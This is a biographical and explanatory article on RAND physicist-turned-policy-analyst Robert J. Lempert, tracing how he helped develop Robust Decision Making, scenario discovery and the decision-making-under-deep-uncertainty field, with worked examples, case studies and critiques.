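# Robert J. Lempert: from physics to decision-making under deep uncertainty

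## Training in physics and the move to RAND

Robert J. Lempert is a physicist by training who has worked since the mid-1980s at RAND, the policy research institute in Santa Monica, California. He studies how to make good decisions when nobody can forecast the results. With colleagues at RAND he developed Robust Decision Making (RDM), which uses computer models to test plans against many possible futures instead of predicting one. According to Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert* (2018), a profile based largely on his own words, several cities and water agencies had begun to use such techniques, and the World Bank had begun to include them in its guidelines for water systems. RAND's staff profile, *Robert J. Lempert*, listed him in November 2026 as a principal researcher and a professor of policy analysis at the RAND School of Public Policy. He led RAND's Pardee Center, which works on methods for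 long-term policy, for many years but no longer directs it.

### Stanford and Harvard

Lempert earned his first degree, in physics and political science, at Stanford University. He then earned a master's in applied physics and science policy and a doctorate in applied physics at Harvard University. He found the combination of subjects at Stanford strange, and told Scientia that the "beautiful, elegant, precise models" of physics seemed alien to the study of politics.

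In an interview with Zócalo Public Square, he credited three teachers. Lloyd Walker, his high school mathematics teacher in the San Francisco Bay Area, cemented his interest in science. Mel Schwartz, whom he remembered as demanding and exuberant, taught him physics at college, and Nan Keohane taught him political theory at Stanford. He also said that the double major had shaped much of his career.

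At Harvard he studied condensed matter physics, the branch that deals mostly with solids and liquids. During those years, Hass, Lempert and Ehrenreich published a paper in *Physical Review Letters* (1984) on how electrons behave in semiconductor alloys whose atoms and bond lengths vary at random. In a perfect crystal, one small arrangement of atoms repeats endlessly, so a theorist can solve the whole solid by solving a single unit. The solution includes the range of energies that no electron in the material can have, and the width of that gap largely determines which colors of light the material absorbs.

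Mixing a second element into the crystal disrupts its repeating pattern in two ways. Which kind of atom occupies a given site is random, and because different atoms form bonds of different lengths, the atoms shift from the positions they would hold in a regular crystal. Theorists commonly handle such disorder by solving for an imaginary uniform material that scatters electrons as the random one does on average.

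The Lempert on this paper is almost certainly the same man. Henry Ehrenreich was a condensed matter theorist at Harvard and directed its Materials Research Laboratory, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Henry Ehrenreich*, and Lempert was a graduate student in the same field there before he went to RAND. Ehrenreich also worked in policy for many years. According to the Harvard Gazette (2010), he led the American Physical Society's study group on solar cells from 1977 to 1981, testified before Congress in 1985 and sat for twenty years on a materials council of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for speculative research. Lempert mentions neither Ehrenreich nor the alloys when he explains to Scientia and Zócalo how he came to his later work, so those accounts don't show that Ehrenreich was a model for him.

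The American Physical Society elected Lempert a fellow in 2003 for his work on policy rather than alloys, after its forum on physics and society nominated him. The society cited him for showing how modern computing and insights from the study of complex adaptive systems (systems such as economies, whose parts keep adjusting to one another) could help with policy problems in science, technology and the environment.

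### An argument about combat models

The biographies don't make clear what Lempert first did at RAND. According to *Robert J Lempert*, an undated author's note on Google Play, he led studies of science and technology planning for DARPA. The author's note to a 2003 book, reproduced on AbeBooks, describes him as a senior physical scientist who had recently concentrated on science and technology policy. Trellis' *Robert Lempert*, which dates from after 2007, adds national security strategy and technology investment to his subjects, and the White House science office, the Department of Energy and several multinational firms to his clients. None of the three gives dates for the studies, so he could have done the DARPA work in his first years at RAND or in the decade after.

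He has been much more specific about a dispute that was going on when he arrived. In the early 1980s RAND had put great effort into computer simulations of combat, which were meant to guide decisions about weapons purchases and strategy. As computers became more powerful, the simulations could include more detail. Everyone involved knew the old complaint that armies plan for the last war, and knew that the simulations were imperfect, but they disagreed about whether they were still useful for such important decisions.

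Lempert illustrates this with a story from the Falklands war of 1982, which he presumably heard second hand, since he joined RAND a few years later. Argentine forces landed on the islands in early April, and a British task force sailed for the South Atlantic a few days later. RAND's model builders knew the forces on both sides in detail and had a month to run their models (two months, in another of his tellings), so the sceptics there challenged them to forecast the battle. The builders declined, explaining that their models were only for "insight". Lempert told Scientia that "it wasn't entirely clear what that meant".

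This is weak evidence against the simulations, because nobody ran them and so nobody knows how accurate a forecast would have been. The embarrassing part was that the builders could not explain what their models were good for other than prediction.

Lempert also disagrees with the sceptics, who he thinks asked the wrong question. Even a simulation that gave exact odds for every outcome of the battle would not have settled which ships the British should bring or how to use them, while a much cruder one might have helped with both decisions. The British won but lost a ship to an unexpectedly effective missile attack. A planner who had seen this happen in a few simulated battles would have had reason to re-examine the fleet's defenses, even without knowing how likely such an attack was.

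Steve Bankes, a computer scientist at RAND, worked out the explanation that the model builders had lacked. In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), he distinguished two uses of models that people often confuse. A consolidative model combines everything known about a system. Once its builders have checked it against reality, they can use it in place of the real system to predict what will happen. Exploratory modeling is for cases where no such check is possible, because data are missing, theories conflict, or the future is uncertain in ways that more research will not resolve. The analyst runs the model with one set of assumptions, then changes them and runs it again, without treating any run as a forecast.

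Ten thousand runs of a bad model can still be useful, depending on the question. If someone claims that a plan is safe, a single plausible run in which it fails is enough to put the claim in doubt, even if the model is wrong about much else. Runs can also suggest hypotheses that nobody had thought of. An analyst can also look across the whole collection to see which plan holds up in most of the runs, which a single run cannot show. But if the model leaves out a mechanism altogether, no choice of inputs will reveal it.

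The timing had to do with the price of computing. The standard methods of decision analysis took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, when computer time was scarce and it made sense to seek one best answer from one best estimate. Bankes anticipated that computing would become cheap and widely available. Running a model forward repeatedly is also a simple job for a computer. It does not require equations that an analyst can solve for the best plan, so the models can keep more of the real system's complexity.

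### Three problems in the early 1990s

Bankes was not the only researcher at RAND to face this difficulty. Lempert and Popper write in a joint account that RDM grew out of work that began there in the early 1990s, when they were separately struggling with problems unrelated to combat.

Steven Popper, an economist with a doctorate from Berkeley, was studying how the communist societies of eastern Europe might become market economies. According to the biographical notes in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), which Popper co-edited, President Václav Havel invited him to advise the government of Czechoslovakia, and he consulted for the World Bank on industrial restructuring in Hungary. Lempert was studying climate change. He and Popper describe both subjects as potentially "non-equilibrium", meaning that the system may not return to a familiar balance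 after a disturbance, in which case its past behavior is a poor guide. An economist could hardly estimate how a planned economy turns into a market one from the record of economies that had never tried it, and the climate was moving outside the range in which people had observed it.

Lempert calls climate change a "wicked" problem, one that people do not properly understand until they have a solution. The science contains uncertainties that will not go away in time, small causes may have disproportionate effects, and any policy, including doing nothing, raises questions of fairness between present and future generations. He told Scientia that the available tools "required us to assume more than we could possibly know".

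Lempert dates his change of mind to a 1991 meeting at the Santa Fe Institute, a center for the study of complex systems in New Mexico. Bankes and Bruce Murray of the California Institute of Technology were also there. Lempert recalls that the talk at the meeting crystallized the idea that an analyst could do without best estimates and use the computer to test a plan against a million different assumptions. Bankes's paper appeared two years later, so colleagues were evidently discussing the idea before it reached print. Lempert's account is less clear about when Popper joined them, but by 2003 Lempert, Bankes and Popper were writing together.

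Almost all of this history comes from the participants' own accounts, many of them given long afterwards, and founders tend to make their stories neater than the events were. The main outline is still plausible. Each man had an important question about the future and a set of tools that would not work without a forecast.

### Deep uncertainty and predict-then-act

The name they used for this condition was deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the next one hundred years*, gave the definition that Marchau and colleagues still used sixteen years later. Uncertainty is deep when the experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any one or more of the following:

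- which models describe how the parts of the system affect one another;
- what probabilities to attach to the main quantities in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Deep uncertainty can therefore come from disagreement as well as ignorance. If two groups of experts are each confident in different numbers and neither can persuade the other, the people who have to decide still face deep uncertainty. The third item goes beyond the ordinary meaning of "uncertainty", since a dispute over whether to put cheap power or a stable coastline first is more about values than facts.

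Lempert's name for the usual way of proceeding is predict-then-act. The analyst first gets everyone to agree on how likely each future is, and then ranks the options. In its standard form the ranking goes by expected value, which the analyst finds by multiplying a plan's value in each future by the probability of that future and adding up the results:

expected value of a plan = (p₁ × u₁) + (p₂ × u₂) + …

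Here p₁ is the probability of the first future and u₁ is what the plan is worth if that future occurs. The best plan is the one with the highest total. Each part of the definition of deep uncertainty removes something this sum needs. Without agreed probabilities, there are no p's. The u's require both an agreed model, to work out what a plan would lead to, and agreed values, to judge what that result is worth.

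Suppose a town must choose between a cheap, low sea wall and an expensive, high one. The low wall is worth 10 to the town if the sea rises slowly, but it floods and costs the town 20 if the sea rises fast. The high wall is worth 4 either way. An expert who puts the chance of a fast rise at 10 percent calculates an expected value of 7 for the low wall and recommends it. A second expert, who puts the chance at 30 percent, calculates an expected value of only 1 for the low wall and recommends the high one. The two walls have the same expected value when the chance is 20 percent. If the evidence cannot show whether the true chance is above or below that, people end up arguing about a number nobody can settle instead of about the walls. People who already want one of the walls then have reason to pick the expert who suits them, which is how Lempert thinks deep uncertainty feeds political gridlock.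 Opponents of a policy can also attack the forecast behind it without discussing the policy.

Lempert grants that good forecasts improve decisions where they exist. The harder objection is that analysts should state probabilities even when the evidence for them is weak. Marchau and colleagues report that many in climate research think uncertainty about future emissions rules out reliable probabilities for the future climate. Others answer that if experts decline to give odds, people who know less will make up their own. That seems right, since the town has to build some wall, and whichever it picks implies a probability above or below 20 percent. But stating odds does not help two parties whose odds differ, and such disagreement is part of the definition of deep uncertainty.

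Marchau and colleagues offer the Channel Tunnel between England and France as a cautionary example. Most of the studies done beforehand left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry companies would make in response. They greatly overestimated the tunnel's revenue, and twenty years after it opened in 1994, passenger numbers had still not reached the forecasts. The case shows how expensive a confident forecast can be, but not that another method would have done better, because an analyst who never thought of cheap flights would have left them out of a thousand exploratory runs too.

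Lempert and his colleagues proposed reversing the order of work. Analysts would start with a plan that somebody favored and search for the futures in which it fails. They would consider how likely those futures are only later, or not at all.

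## The methods he built with Popper, Bankes and Bryant

### Adaptive plans against fixed ones

Climate policy was an early test of the reversed order of work. Most quantitative studies at the time looked for the schedule of emissions cuts that best balanced long-term costs and benefits, which required estimates of both. In *When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits* (1996), Lempert, Bankes and the climate scientist Michael Schlesinger compared three policies without settling on either estimate. "Do-a-Little" and "Emissions-Stabilization" were fixed policies with many advocates, who had different expectations about the eventual effects of climate change. The third was an adaptive strategy, which was adjusted as the climate and the economy developed.

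The three men ran linked models of the climate and the economy under a wide range of assumptions, including abrupt climate change and technical breakthroughs that made emissions cuts much cheaper. Each fixed policy did well when the estimate behind it was right but could fail badly otherwise. The adaptive strategy avoided the large errors. As they said, this was unsurprising, because a policy that can correct its mistakes ought to beat one that can't, provided governments notice the signs in time and act on them. The comparison was still useful because the usual search for a single best plan works poorly for policies that change along the way.

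In 2000 Lempert and David Robalino asked whether governments should add subsidies for energy-saving technology to a carbon tax. Lempert and Robalino simulated a varied population of energy users under 1,611 combinations of assumptions, as the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad recount in *Tough enough?* (2020). The tax and subsidy together could beat the tax alone if users had different preferences and if the technology either became cheaper with scale or spread as adopters learned about it. Lempert's chapter on RDM, *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), demonstrates the method on the same two policies.

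### Regret

The 2003 book by Lempert, Popper and Bankes brought these pieces together and applied them to a problem a century long. Lempert and colleagues judged each plan by its regret, which compares the plan with the best one available in the same future:

regret of a plan in a future = best plan's result there − this plan's result there

Suppose there are two plans and two possible futures.

| | Result in future 1 | Result in future 2 | Regret in future 1 | Regret in future 2 |
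|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Plan B | 70 | 60 | 30 | 0 |

Plan A's largest regret is 50 and plan B's is 30, so B is the safer choice for anyone who mainly wants to avoid a bad mistake. Probabilities can then help compare the plans. If p is the chance of future 1, A's expected value is 100p + 10(1 − p) and B's is 70p + 60(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.625, so A has the higher expected value only if future 1 is more than 62.5 percent likely. Someone who puts the chance at 20 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can both accept B without agreeing on a forecast. If one of them puts it at 80 percent, they still disagree, but they know their disagreement depends on whether the chance is above 62.5 percent.

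The statistician L. J. Savage had proposed choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Lempert and colleagues adapted his rule, partly because it can give too much weight to unlikely disasters. They defined a robust strategy more loosely, as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures and under different views of what counts as a good result. They didn't specify how small the regret had to be.

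### A century of sustainable development

Their example used Wonderland, a simple model of the economy, population and environment, which they modified to represent a rich North and a poorer South. In the model, pollution above an unknown threshold damages the environment. The 43 inputs include growth rates, the cost of reducing pollution and how well future governments respond to trouble. The main policy choice was how much to speed up "decoupling", the rate at which innovation reduces the pollution from each unit of output. They used four measures of success to represent different values. Two covered only the North and two covered the whole world. In each pair, one measure counted income and length of life, and the other also counted the environment.

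They began with 16 fixed strategies, each raising the decoupling rate by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each region. "Slight Speed-Up", which added one point in both, did well on income and longevity in the North. But it failed badly on the measure that counted the environment worldwide in futures where the economy grew faster than decoupling could offset. "Crash Effort" did well in many of those futures but wasted money in futures where the problem would largely have gone away without it. A computer search found a wide range of futures in which each of the 16 failed by at least one measure.

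Slight Speed-Up did work in Wonderland's versions of three well-known scenarios from the Global Scenario Group, a team of sustainability researchers. A planner who checked only those three would have called it robust, but it would have failed under slightly different assumptions. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the original scenarios were much richer than Wonderland's versions, but the example is still a good argument against relying on a few scenarios.

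Next they tried strategies with milestones. One of these, "No Increase", required decoupling to keep pace with economic growth in both regions from 2010, whatever the cost. In its worst future, reducing pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and the policy wrecked the southern economy. Its regret in that future was 13 percentage points, on a scale where the twentieth century would score about 2.

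So they added "Safety Valve", a strategy that kept the milestones but relaxed them whenever the annual cost passed 1 percent of a region's output. It failed, with a regret above 2 points, in only 51 of the 2,278 futures they tested. The worst of these combined rapid growth with a fragile environment, and unchecked pollution caused waves of epidemics in the South. A strategy that enforced looser milestones regardless of cost did better on average across those 51 futures.

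They brought in probabilities only at this point. Each of the 51 futures would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures before the stricter strategy had the lower expected regret. That works out to a combined probability of almost 19 percent for the 51 futures, against about 2 percent if all the futures were equally likely. Whether 19 percent is too high is debatable, and the threshold also depends on which futures the analysts chose to sample. A different range for the cost of reducing pollution would have changed it. Lempert and colleagues say explicitly that the exercise was a demonstration and not a basis for policy.

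It is hard to tell from the book who did what. Lempert, Popper and Bankes thank Judy Larson for steering "three authors with different styles toward a unified prose". Exploratory modeling came from Bankes. They also name Assumption-Based Planning as a key inspiration. James Dewar, a RAND colleague, had developed this method to search an existing plan for the assumptions most likely to make it fail.

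The software was the Computer Assisted Reasoning system (CARs), from a company called Evolving Logic. It could run almost any model over large sets of assumptions and display the results. In *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems*, Bankes writes as one of the system's builders and lists support for adaptive strategies and for human judgment among its design goals. Evolving Logic's name for the method was Robust Adaptive Planning (RAP). The 2003 book applied RAP, parts of which analysts had already used on military procurement and higher education.

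### The steps of Robust Decision Making

In 2006 Lempert, Popper, Bankes and David Groves, who had helped with the data analysis for the book, published *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* in *Management Science*. The 2003 search had been mostly for single worst cases, while the 2006 method searched for clusters of futures in which a plan fails, which analysts could then describe to decision makers as scenarios. The four wrote that analysts should look for the best plan in the ordinary way where people understand the risks well, and that even under deep uncertainty RDM "does not determine the best strategy". It reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs and leaves the choice to the people responsible.

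*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the steps with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in southern California. In 2005 the agency planned, without considering climate change, to increase its use of groundwater by 75 percent and of recycled water by 600 percent. RAND helped it revisit the plan in 2007.

The participants first frame the decision by listing the uncertainties they can't control, the actions they can take, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect actions to results. The agency decided that its plan would count as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the best estimate.

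Analysts then run the cases. RAND tested the plan under 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry out its projects.

The third step is to find when the plan fails. It failed in about 120 of the 200 cases, and three of the six uncertain factors explained most of the failures: rainfall dropped by at least 10 percent, at least 3 percent less of it seeped into the aquifers, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. These failures occurred only when all three happened together.

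Last, the participants weigh the trade-offs and revise the plan. RAND compared the original plan with others, including one in which the agency would check the gap between supply and demand every five years and add projects if it grew too large. This change alone reduced the number of failures to about 30. Doing everything on the list at once would have removed nearly all of them but was the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose the adaptive version with some extra early work on recycling and on storing water for dry years, which left 25 failures. If the participants had found a new weakness they weren't willing to accept, they would have repeated the process.

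### Scenario discovery

A person can pick out three factors from six by eye, but some models have dozens. In *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (2007), Groves and Lempert used statistics to find the important scenarios in many runs of a California water model. Benjamin Bryant and Lempert developed the approach further, under the name scenario discovery, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). An algorithm starts with a "box" that contains every run and repeatedly trims off slices with few failures. The limits of the final box are simple conditions, such as "rainfall below this level and costs above that one".

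Analysts judge a box partly by its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density, the share of runs inside it that are failures. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs fail, and the conditions that define a box capture 180 runs, 150 of them failures. Its coverage is 150 out of 200, or 75 percent, and its density is 150 out of 180, or 83 percent. Tightening the conditions usually raises density and lowers coverage. Analysts also consider the number of conditions, because a scenario with nine is hard to remember or use.

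Bryant and Lempert's test case was "25×25", a proposal that the United States get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They ran a model 882 times and looked for what the most expensive tenth of the runs had in common. Lempert (2016) reproduces part of the analysis in a set of slides, *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV*. Four factors defined the main high-cost scenario, and the cost of producing biofuel was the weakest of them. When Bryant and Lempert repeated the search on random subsets of the runs, it selected biofuel cost 90 percent of the time, which suggests that the factor belonged in the scenario. But a separate significance test gave it a value of 0.19, which did not meet a standard threshold. Because the two checks disagreed, deciding whether to include biofuel cost still required judgment, even with the algorithm.

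### The Colorado River

One of the largest uses of RDM was a study of the Colorado River, which, according to Scientia, serves 30 million people in seven states and irrigates 15 percent of American agriculture. Lempert has often presented the study, but it was his RAND colleagues Groves and Jordan Fischbach who helped the federal Bureau of Reclamation with it in 2012.

The analysts used the Bureau's model of the river. According to Lempert, they tested the current management plan in 24,000 futures and scored the results on 26 measures, from water supply to recreation. The futures combined about a thousand climate projections with several demand forecasts and different assumptions about how later managers would behave. Whether the current plan failed depended mostly on the river's average flow over fifty years and on how dry its driest eight-year period was.

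Evan Bloom, also at RAND, later used the results to draw up a timetable. If flows in the lower basin dropped below the historical record, managers would need no additional water by 2020, 1.9 million acre-feet a year by 2030 and 3.9 million by 2060 to meet their delivery goals in 90 percent of futures. They could start on this path and switch to another as they learned more about the river. All the adaptive strategies failed in the driest futures, and Lempert suggests in his slides that more radical measures, such as wider use of water markets, might be necessary. Bloom also calculated how likely those futures would have to be before managers should abandon the current approach, a threshold similar to the 62.5 percent one between plans A and B.

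### Two challenges from philosophers

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether RDM's advice makes sense as a rule for choosing. They take the advice to be "robust satisficing", which means preferring the plan that does well enough across the widest range of possibilities.

They suspect that the rule relies on probabilities after all. The Inland Empire plan went from 120 failures in 200 cases to 25. If the cases are equally likely, the chance of failure fell from 60 percent to 12.5 percent, but if they aren't, it is unclear why the lower count matters.

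Instead of counting futures, analysts could count the probability estimates under which the plan has an acceptable expected result. But this seems to require weighting the estimates. A planner who gives equal weight to one expert's estimate of 10 percent and another's of 30 percent has in effect settled on 20 percent.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply on RDM's behalf that when evidence is thin, a reasonable person may have no exact degree of belief, and a set of estimates may describe that person's state of mind better than any single estimate. A weight on an estimate is then not the chance that it is correct. They doubt that this rescues RDM, because its advocates often call probabilities "unknown", as though a correct one existed. The reply also doesn't help with counting futures, because exactly one future will happen.

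A threshold is easier to defend than a count because the reader supplies the odds. The 62.5 percent in the example of plans A and B, for instance, requires no weights. With thousands of futures, though, analysts have to group them first. In the Safety Valve calculation, Lempert and colleagues assumed that each of the 51 failures was as likely as any other failure, and made the same assumption within the remaining futures. The challenge therefore has some force against thresholds too, though readers can see the assumption and change it.

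Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough". Lempert and colleagues cite Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced satisficing, but Simon was mostly concerned with people who consider options one at a time and save effort by stopping at an acceptable one. RDM usually compares plans side by side. Taken literally, "good enough" would allow a climate policy that costs more and cuts emissions less than another policy in every future. The simple answer is to use "good enough" as a filter and also reject any plan that another beats in every future.

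A more interesting defense treats each probability estimate as a voter. If 60 percent of the voters prefer a mix of taxes and subsidies to a tax alone, but the mix comes in two versions, they may split 30–30 and the tax wins with 40 percent. This can't happen if voters approve every option that meets a fixed standard.

However, a plan's regret depends on which other plans are on the list. Add to plans A and B a reckless plan C, which yields 130 in future 1 and loses 500 in future 2. Plan B's largest regret rises from 30 to 60 while A's stays at 50, so A now looks safer than B, although neither plan's results have changed. Mogensen and Thorstad would therefore replace regret with a fixed threshold, especially where the aim is to avoid catastrophe. Lempert and colleagues had defended regret by arguing that leaders want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. That is a real motive, but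 it seems a poor reason to change the ranking of A and B when C is added. Some RDM studies already avoid the problem. The Inland Empire study, for example, used a fixed cost limit. Even so, Mogensen and Thorstad note that other voting methods don't require a "good enough" standard.

Economists have a more practical complaint. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, objects that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a robust and unique solution, though RDM's developers never promised one.

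### Whether it improves decisions

The 2006 paper acknowledged that the claim that RDM leads to better decisions "must be empirically tested". Mogensen and Thorstad think the methods are too young to have a track record, since the results of many decisions made with them won't be known for decades.

RAND's own evidence is mostly case histories. Lempert and colleagues report that the Inland Empire analysis helped build consensus, even among ratepayers who doubted climate change. They also describe a 2007 study of federal terrorism insurance, done while Congress was considering whether to renew the program. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the program would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied that assumption along with 16 others and found that the program saved money under most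 of the assumptions it tried. The analysis exposed a doubtful assumption, though someone who had varied only the compensation figure might have noticed it too. Congress renewed the program, but that doesn't show that the study changed any votes, and RAND is describing its own success.

Parker, Srinivasan, Lempert and a fourth researcher ran two experiments and interviewed experts for *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (2015). In the experiments, people preferred simpler and more accurate scenarios, even when this meant combining several factors into one, but mainly if the factors were similar in kind. The experts found traditional narrative scenarios easier to understand and most useful for setting out a problem. They thought the computer-derived ones contained more relevant information and were better for weighing trade-offs and choosing. These findings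 are about which scenarios people like and find useful, which may not be the ones that help them decide well.

Parker and colleagues themselves stressed that new methods of decision support need formal evaluation. Researchers could begin without waiting decades, by giving similar groups the same planning problem, having some use RDM and others a conventional forecast, and seeing which groups noticed weaknesses planted in the plan.

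More recent papers put the methods to new uses. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) applies scenario discovery to green cities and stress, and considers how to concentrate model runs near the boundary between success and failure. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies robust decision methods to several climate-economy models at once, without assigning a probability to any of them, and finds a case for faster emissions cuts.

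## The research center, the graduate school and the professional society

### Frederick Pardee's center

In 2001 Frederick S. Pardee, a former RAND analyst who had grown rich from apartment buildings, gave RAND $5 million for a center to study the distant future. According to RAND (2003), he had worked there from 1957 to 1971 and also gave $10 million for a similar center at Boston University, where he had studied. RAND named its own center the Pardee Center for Longer Range Global Policy and the Future Human Condition. It studied the world 35 to 200 years ahead, too far off for anyone to check a forecast before acting on it.

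James Dewar, whose Assumption-Based Planning had helped inspire the 2003 book, was the first director. In February 2004 he spoke to the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking. According to the notes in Long Now's *James Dewar* (2004), he defined "long-term" as "characterized by deep uncertainty". By that definition, a problem is long-term because people know so little about it, so even a water agency's next plan can qualify.

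Dewar also showed a small seminar some slides about running models over thousands of scenarios. The slides seemed incomprehensible, and the group challenged him on them. At a lecture the next evening, he explained the same slides through one case, about taxing polluters without giving up economic growth, and they were very compelling. People who promote these methods have since had the same trouble explaining them.

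Lempert became director some time between that lecture and the spring of 2010, when the American Academy in Berlin hosted him as a visitor and listed the directorship as his main job. He apparently held the post for about fifteen years or more.

Under him the center concentrated on Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU), the family of methods that includes RDM. RAND's *Pardee Center for Longer Range Global Policy and the Future Human Condition* describes the center as a laboratory for such methods. The center funds research on new ones, starts projects that use them, and teaches them to people inside and outside RAND. It currently works on climate change, complex systems, and ways of involving the public in analysis.

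The center does this with very little money of its own. According to RAND's advertisement for a new director, the endowment pays for about one person-year of work a year. It covers 35 to 40 percent of the director's time, for research, outreach, fundraising and running the center, and the director must find other projects for the rest. The remaining person-year funding, about 60 percent, is divided among everyone else. That is enough for a pilot study or a paper on a new technique, but a project as large as the Colorado River study needs a client.

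### A new director

RAND advertised the post in November 2025 and planned to start reviewing applications on December 1. By July 2026 RAND listed Nidhi Kalra as director, and its profile of Lempert now calls him the center's "long-time director". Many biographies online are out of date. The Aspen Global Change Institute's *Rob Lempert* still listed him as director in the summer of 2026, as did UCLA, where he is an adjunct professor.

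Kalra has a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon University. According to RAND's *Nidhi Kalra*, she led its work on policy for self-driving cars, including a 2016 study of how many miles such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. She also helped start the World Bank's work on robust decision making in 2013, co-directed another RAND center on decisions under uncertainty, and advised Kamala Harris, then a senator, on technology policy in 2018. Her recent research is on climate change, including the costs and benefits of reaching net zero emissions in Latin America and the Caribbean. She had also organized the DMDU community before it had a formal society, so when RAND chose her as director, she already knew most of the people she would have to work with.

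The Pardee Center belongs to RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division. According to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026), the division also has centers on AI, security and technology; the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence; and China. In a notice for the division's top job, RAND classes the Pardee Center and the Forecasting Initiative as the two "method centers".

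Forecasting work can complement the center's methods, even though those methods began as an alternative to forecasting. When an RDM study ends with a threshold probability, a good forecast can help a planner choose, unless it falls too close to the threshold.

### Teaching at RAND

RAND has run its own graduate school since 1970. In December 2003 Pardee gave the school $10 million, then the largest gift an individual had ever made to RAND, and RAND renamed it the Frederick S. Pardee RAND Graduate School. The school then had 88 students, all working toward doctorates in policy analysis. It still had Pardee's name when RAND announced a campus near Washington in June 2024 (RAND, 2024), and became the RAND School of Public Policy in 2025.

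The graduate school's students spend part of their time on RAND's research projects as on-the-job training. This suits a method like RDM, which is hard to learn from a textbook because much of the work is deciding with a client what to vary and what counts as failure.

Lempert taught a course there on robust decision making. David Johnson, who earned his doctorate at the school in 2013, wrote in a 2018 candidate's statement for the DMDU Society that he had "benefited greatly" from the course. From 2009 Johnson worked with Louisiana officials as lead developer of a model of the state's coastal flood risk. He names two other RAND researchers, Jordan Fischbach and David Groves, as mentors in that work. In 2015 he moved to Purdue University, where his graduate course on adapting to climate change ends with a unit on DMDU, including RDM.

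Lempert's own part in training doctoral students is harder to measure. In the same set of statements, he says that he has "helped train members of our community". Popper says more specifically that he taught DMDU courses at the school and advised dissertations that extended or applied the methods.

### From a workshop to a society

By the early 2010s several groups outside RAND were working on similar problems, particularly in the Netherlands. Kalra brought many of them together. She was working at the World Bank in Washington when it held the first workshop on decisions under deep uncertainty in 2013. The second took place in Santa Monica in 2014. In a statement for the DMDU Society (2020), Kalra says that she hosted both workshops, led the community from 2013 to 2015 and coordinated the group as it became a society.

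About 100 researchers and practitioners attended the third workshop, in Delft in November 2015. Two Dutch universities and Deltares, a Dutch research institute for water, hosted it. RAND, the World Bank, a climate institute in New Zealand and the staff of the Delta Programme, the Dutch government's plan for flood protection and fresh water, helped organize it. Lempert and Kalra co-wrote *Report from the Third workshop on Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* with Haasnoot, Lawrence and other colleagues (2015).

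Three speakers presented different methods for dealing with deep uncertainty, and the earlier example of a town choosing a sea wall can show how they differ. Lempert spoke on RDM, which would stress-test whichever wall somebody favored. Patrick Reed of Cornell University presented multi-objective robust optimization, in which a computer would generate many possible walls and look for those with the best trade-offs between goals such as cost, safety and beach access. Analysts would then test those walls against many futures. Marjolijn Haasnoot of Deltares presented dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which maps out a sequence of actions and the conditions for moving from one to the next. The town might build the low wall on foundations strong enough for the high one, then add the extra height if the sea reached a chosen mark.

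These methods overlap a good deal. The Inland Empire agency's checks every five years and Bloom's timetable for the Colorado River both resemble Haasnoot's idea, and Reed's approach still needs an RDM-style stress test. This overlap made a joint society practical and also means Lempert can't take sole credit for the field.

Much of the discussion in Delft was about why governments were slow to adopt any of the methods. Participants blamed political resistance, short-term thinking, institutional inertia and a lack of experimentation. A panel with members from Indonesia, Bangladesh, Benin and Vietnam added that poorer countries often lack the people, data and models that the analysis requires. Better algorithms would not solve these problems. Afterwards, Lempert and Judy Lawrence, a climate policy researcher in New Zealand, designed a session for the next workshop to bring in political scientists,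 according to a post on the DMDU Society blog.

At the end of the Delft meeting, the participants endorsed the launch of the Society for Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty. Its members held their first elections that December, for one-year terms, and Lempert became the first president. The other founders included Jan Kwakkel of Delft University of Technology, who was later vice president for several years, and Julie Rozenberg, a World Bank economist and the main organizer of the 2016 meeting.

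Kwakkel also wrote much of the software that people in the field now use. In the 1990s, few ready-made tools existed for analyzing decisions under deep uncertainty, so Popper and others founded Evolving Logic in 1997 to build them. Graduate students can now start with Kwakkel's exploratory modeling workbench, a free Python library that covers nearly all the field's main computing techniques.

### Lempert's presidency

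The society spent its first year largely on setting itself up. According to the DMDU Society's *News from the Society for Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2016), the officers drafted rules for members to comment on and ratify in that December's elections. They also proposed a butterfly-like logo based on a plot of the Lorenz equations, the standard example of a system in which tiny initial differences lead to very different results.

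Popper, the first chair for education, started an annual training day in November 2016, which is now a regular part of the society's meetings. The society met in Oxford in 2017 and near Los Angeles in 2018.

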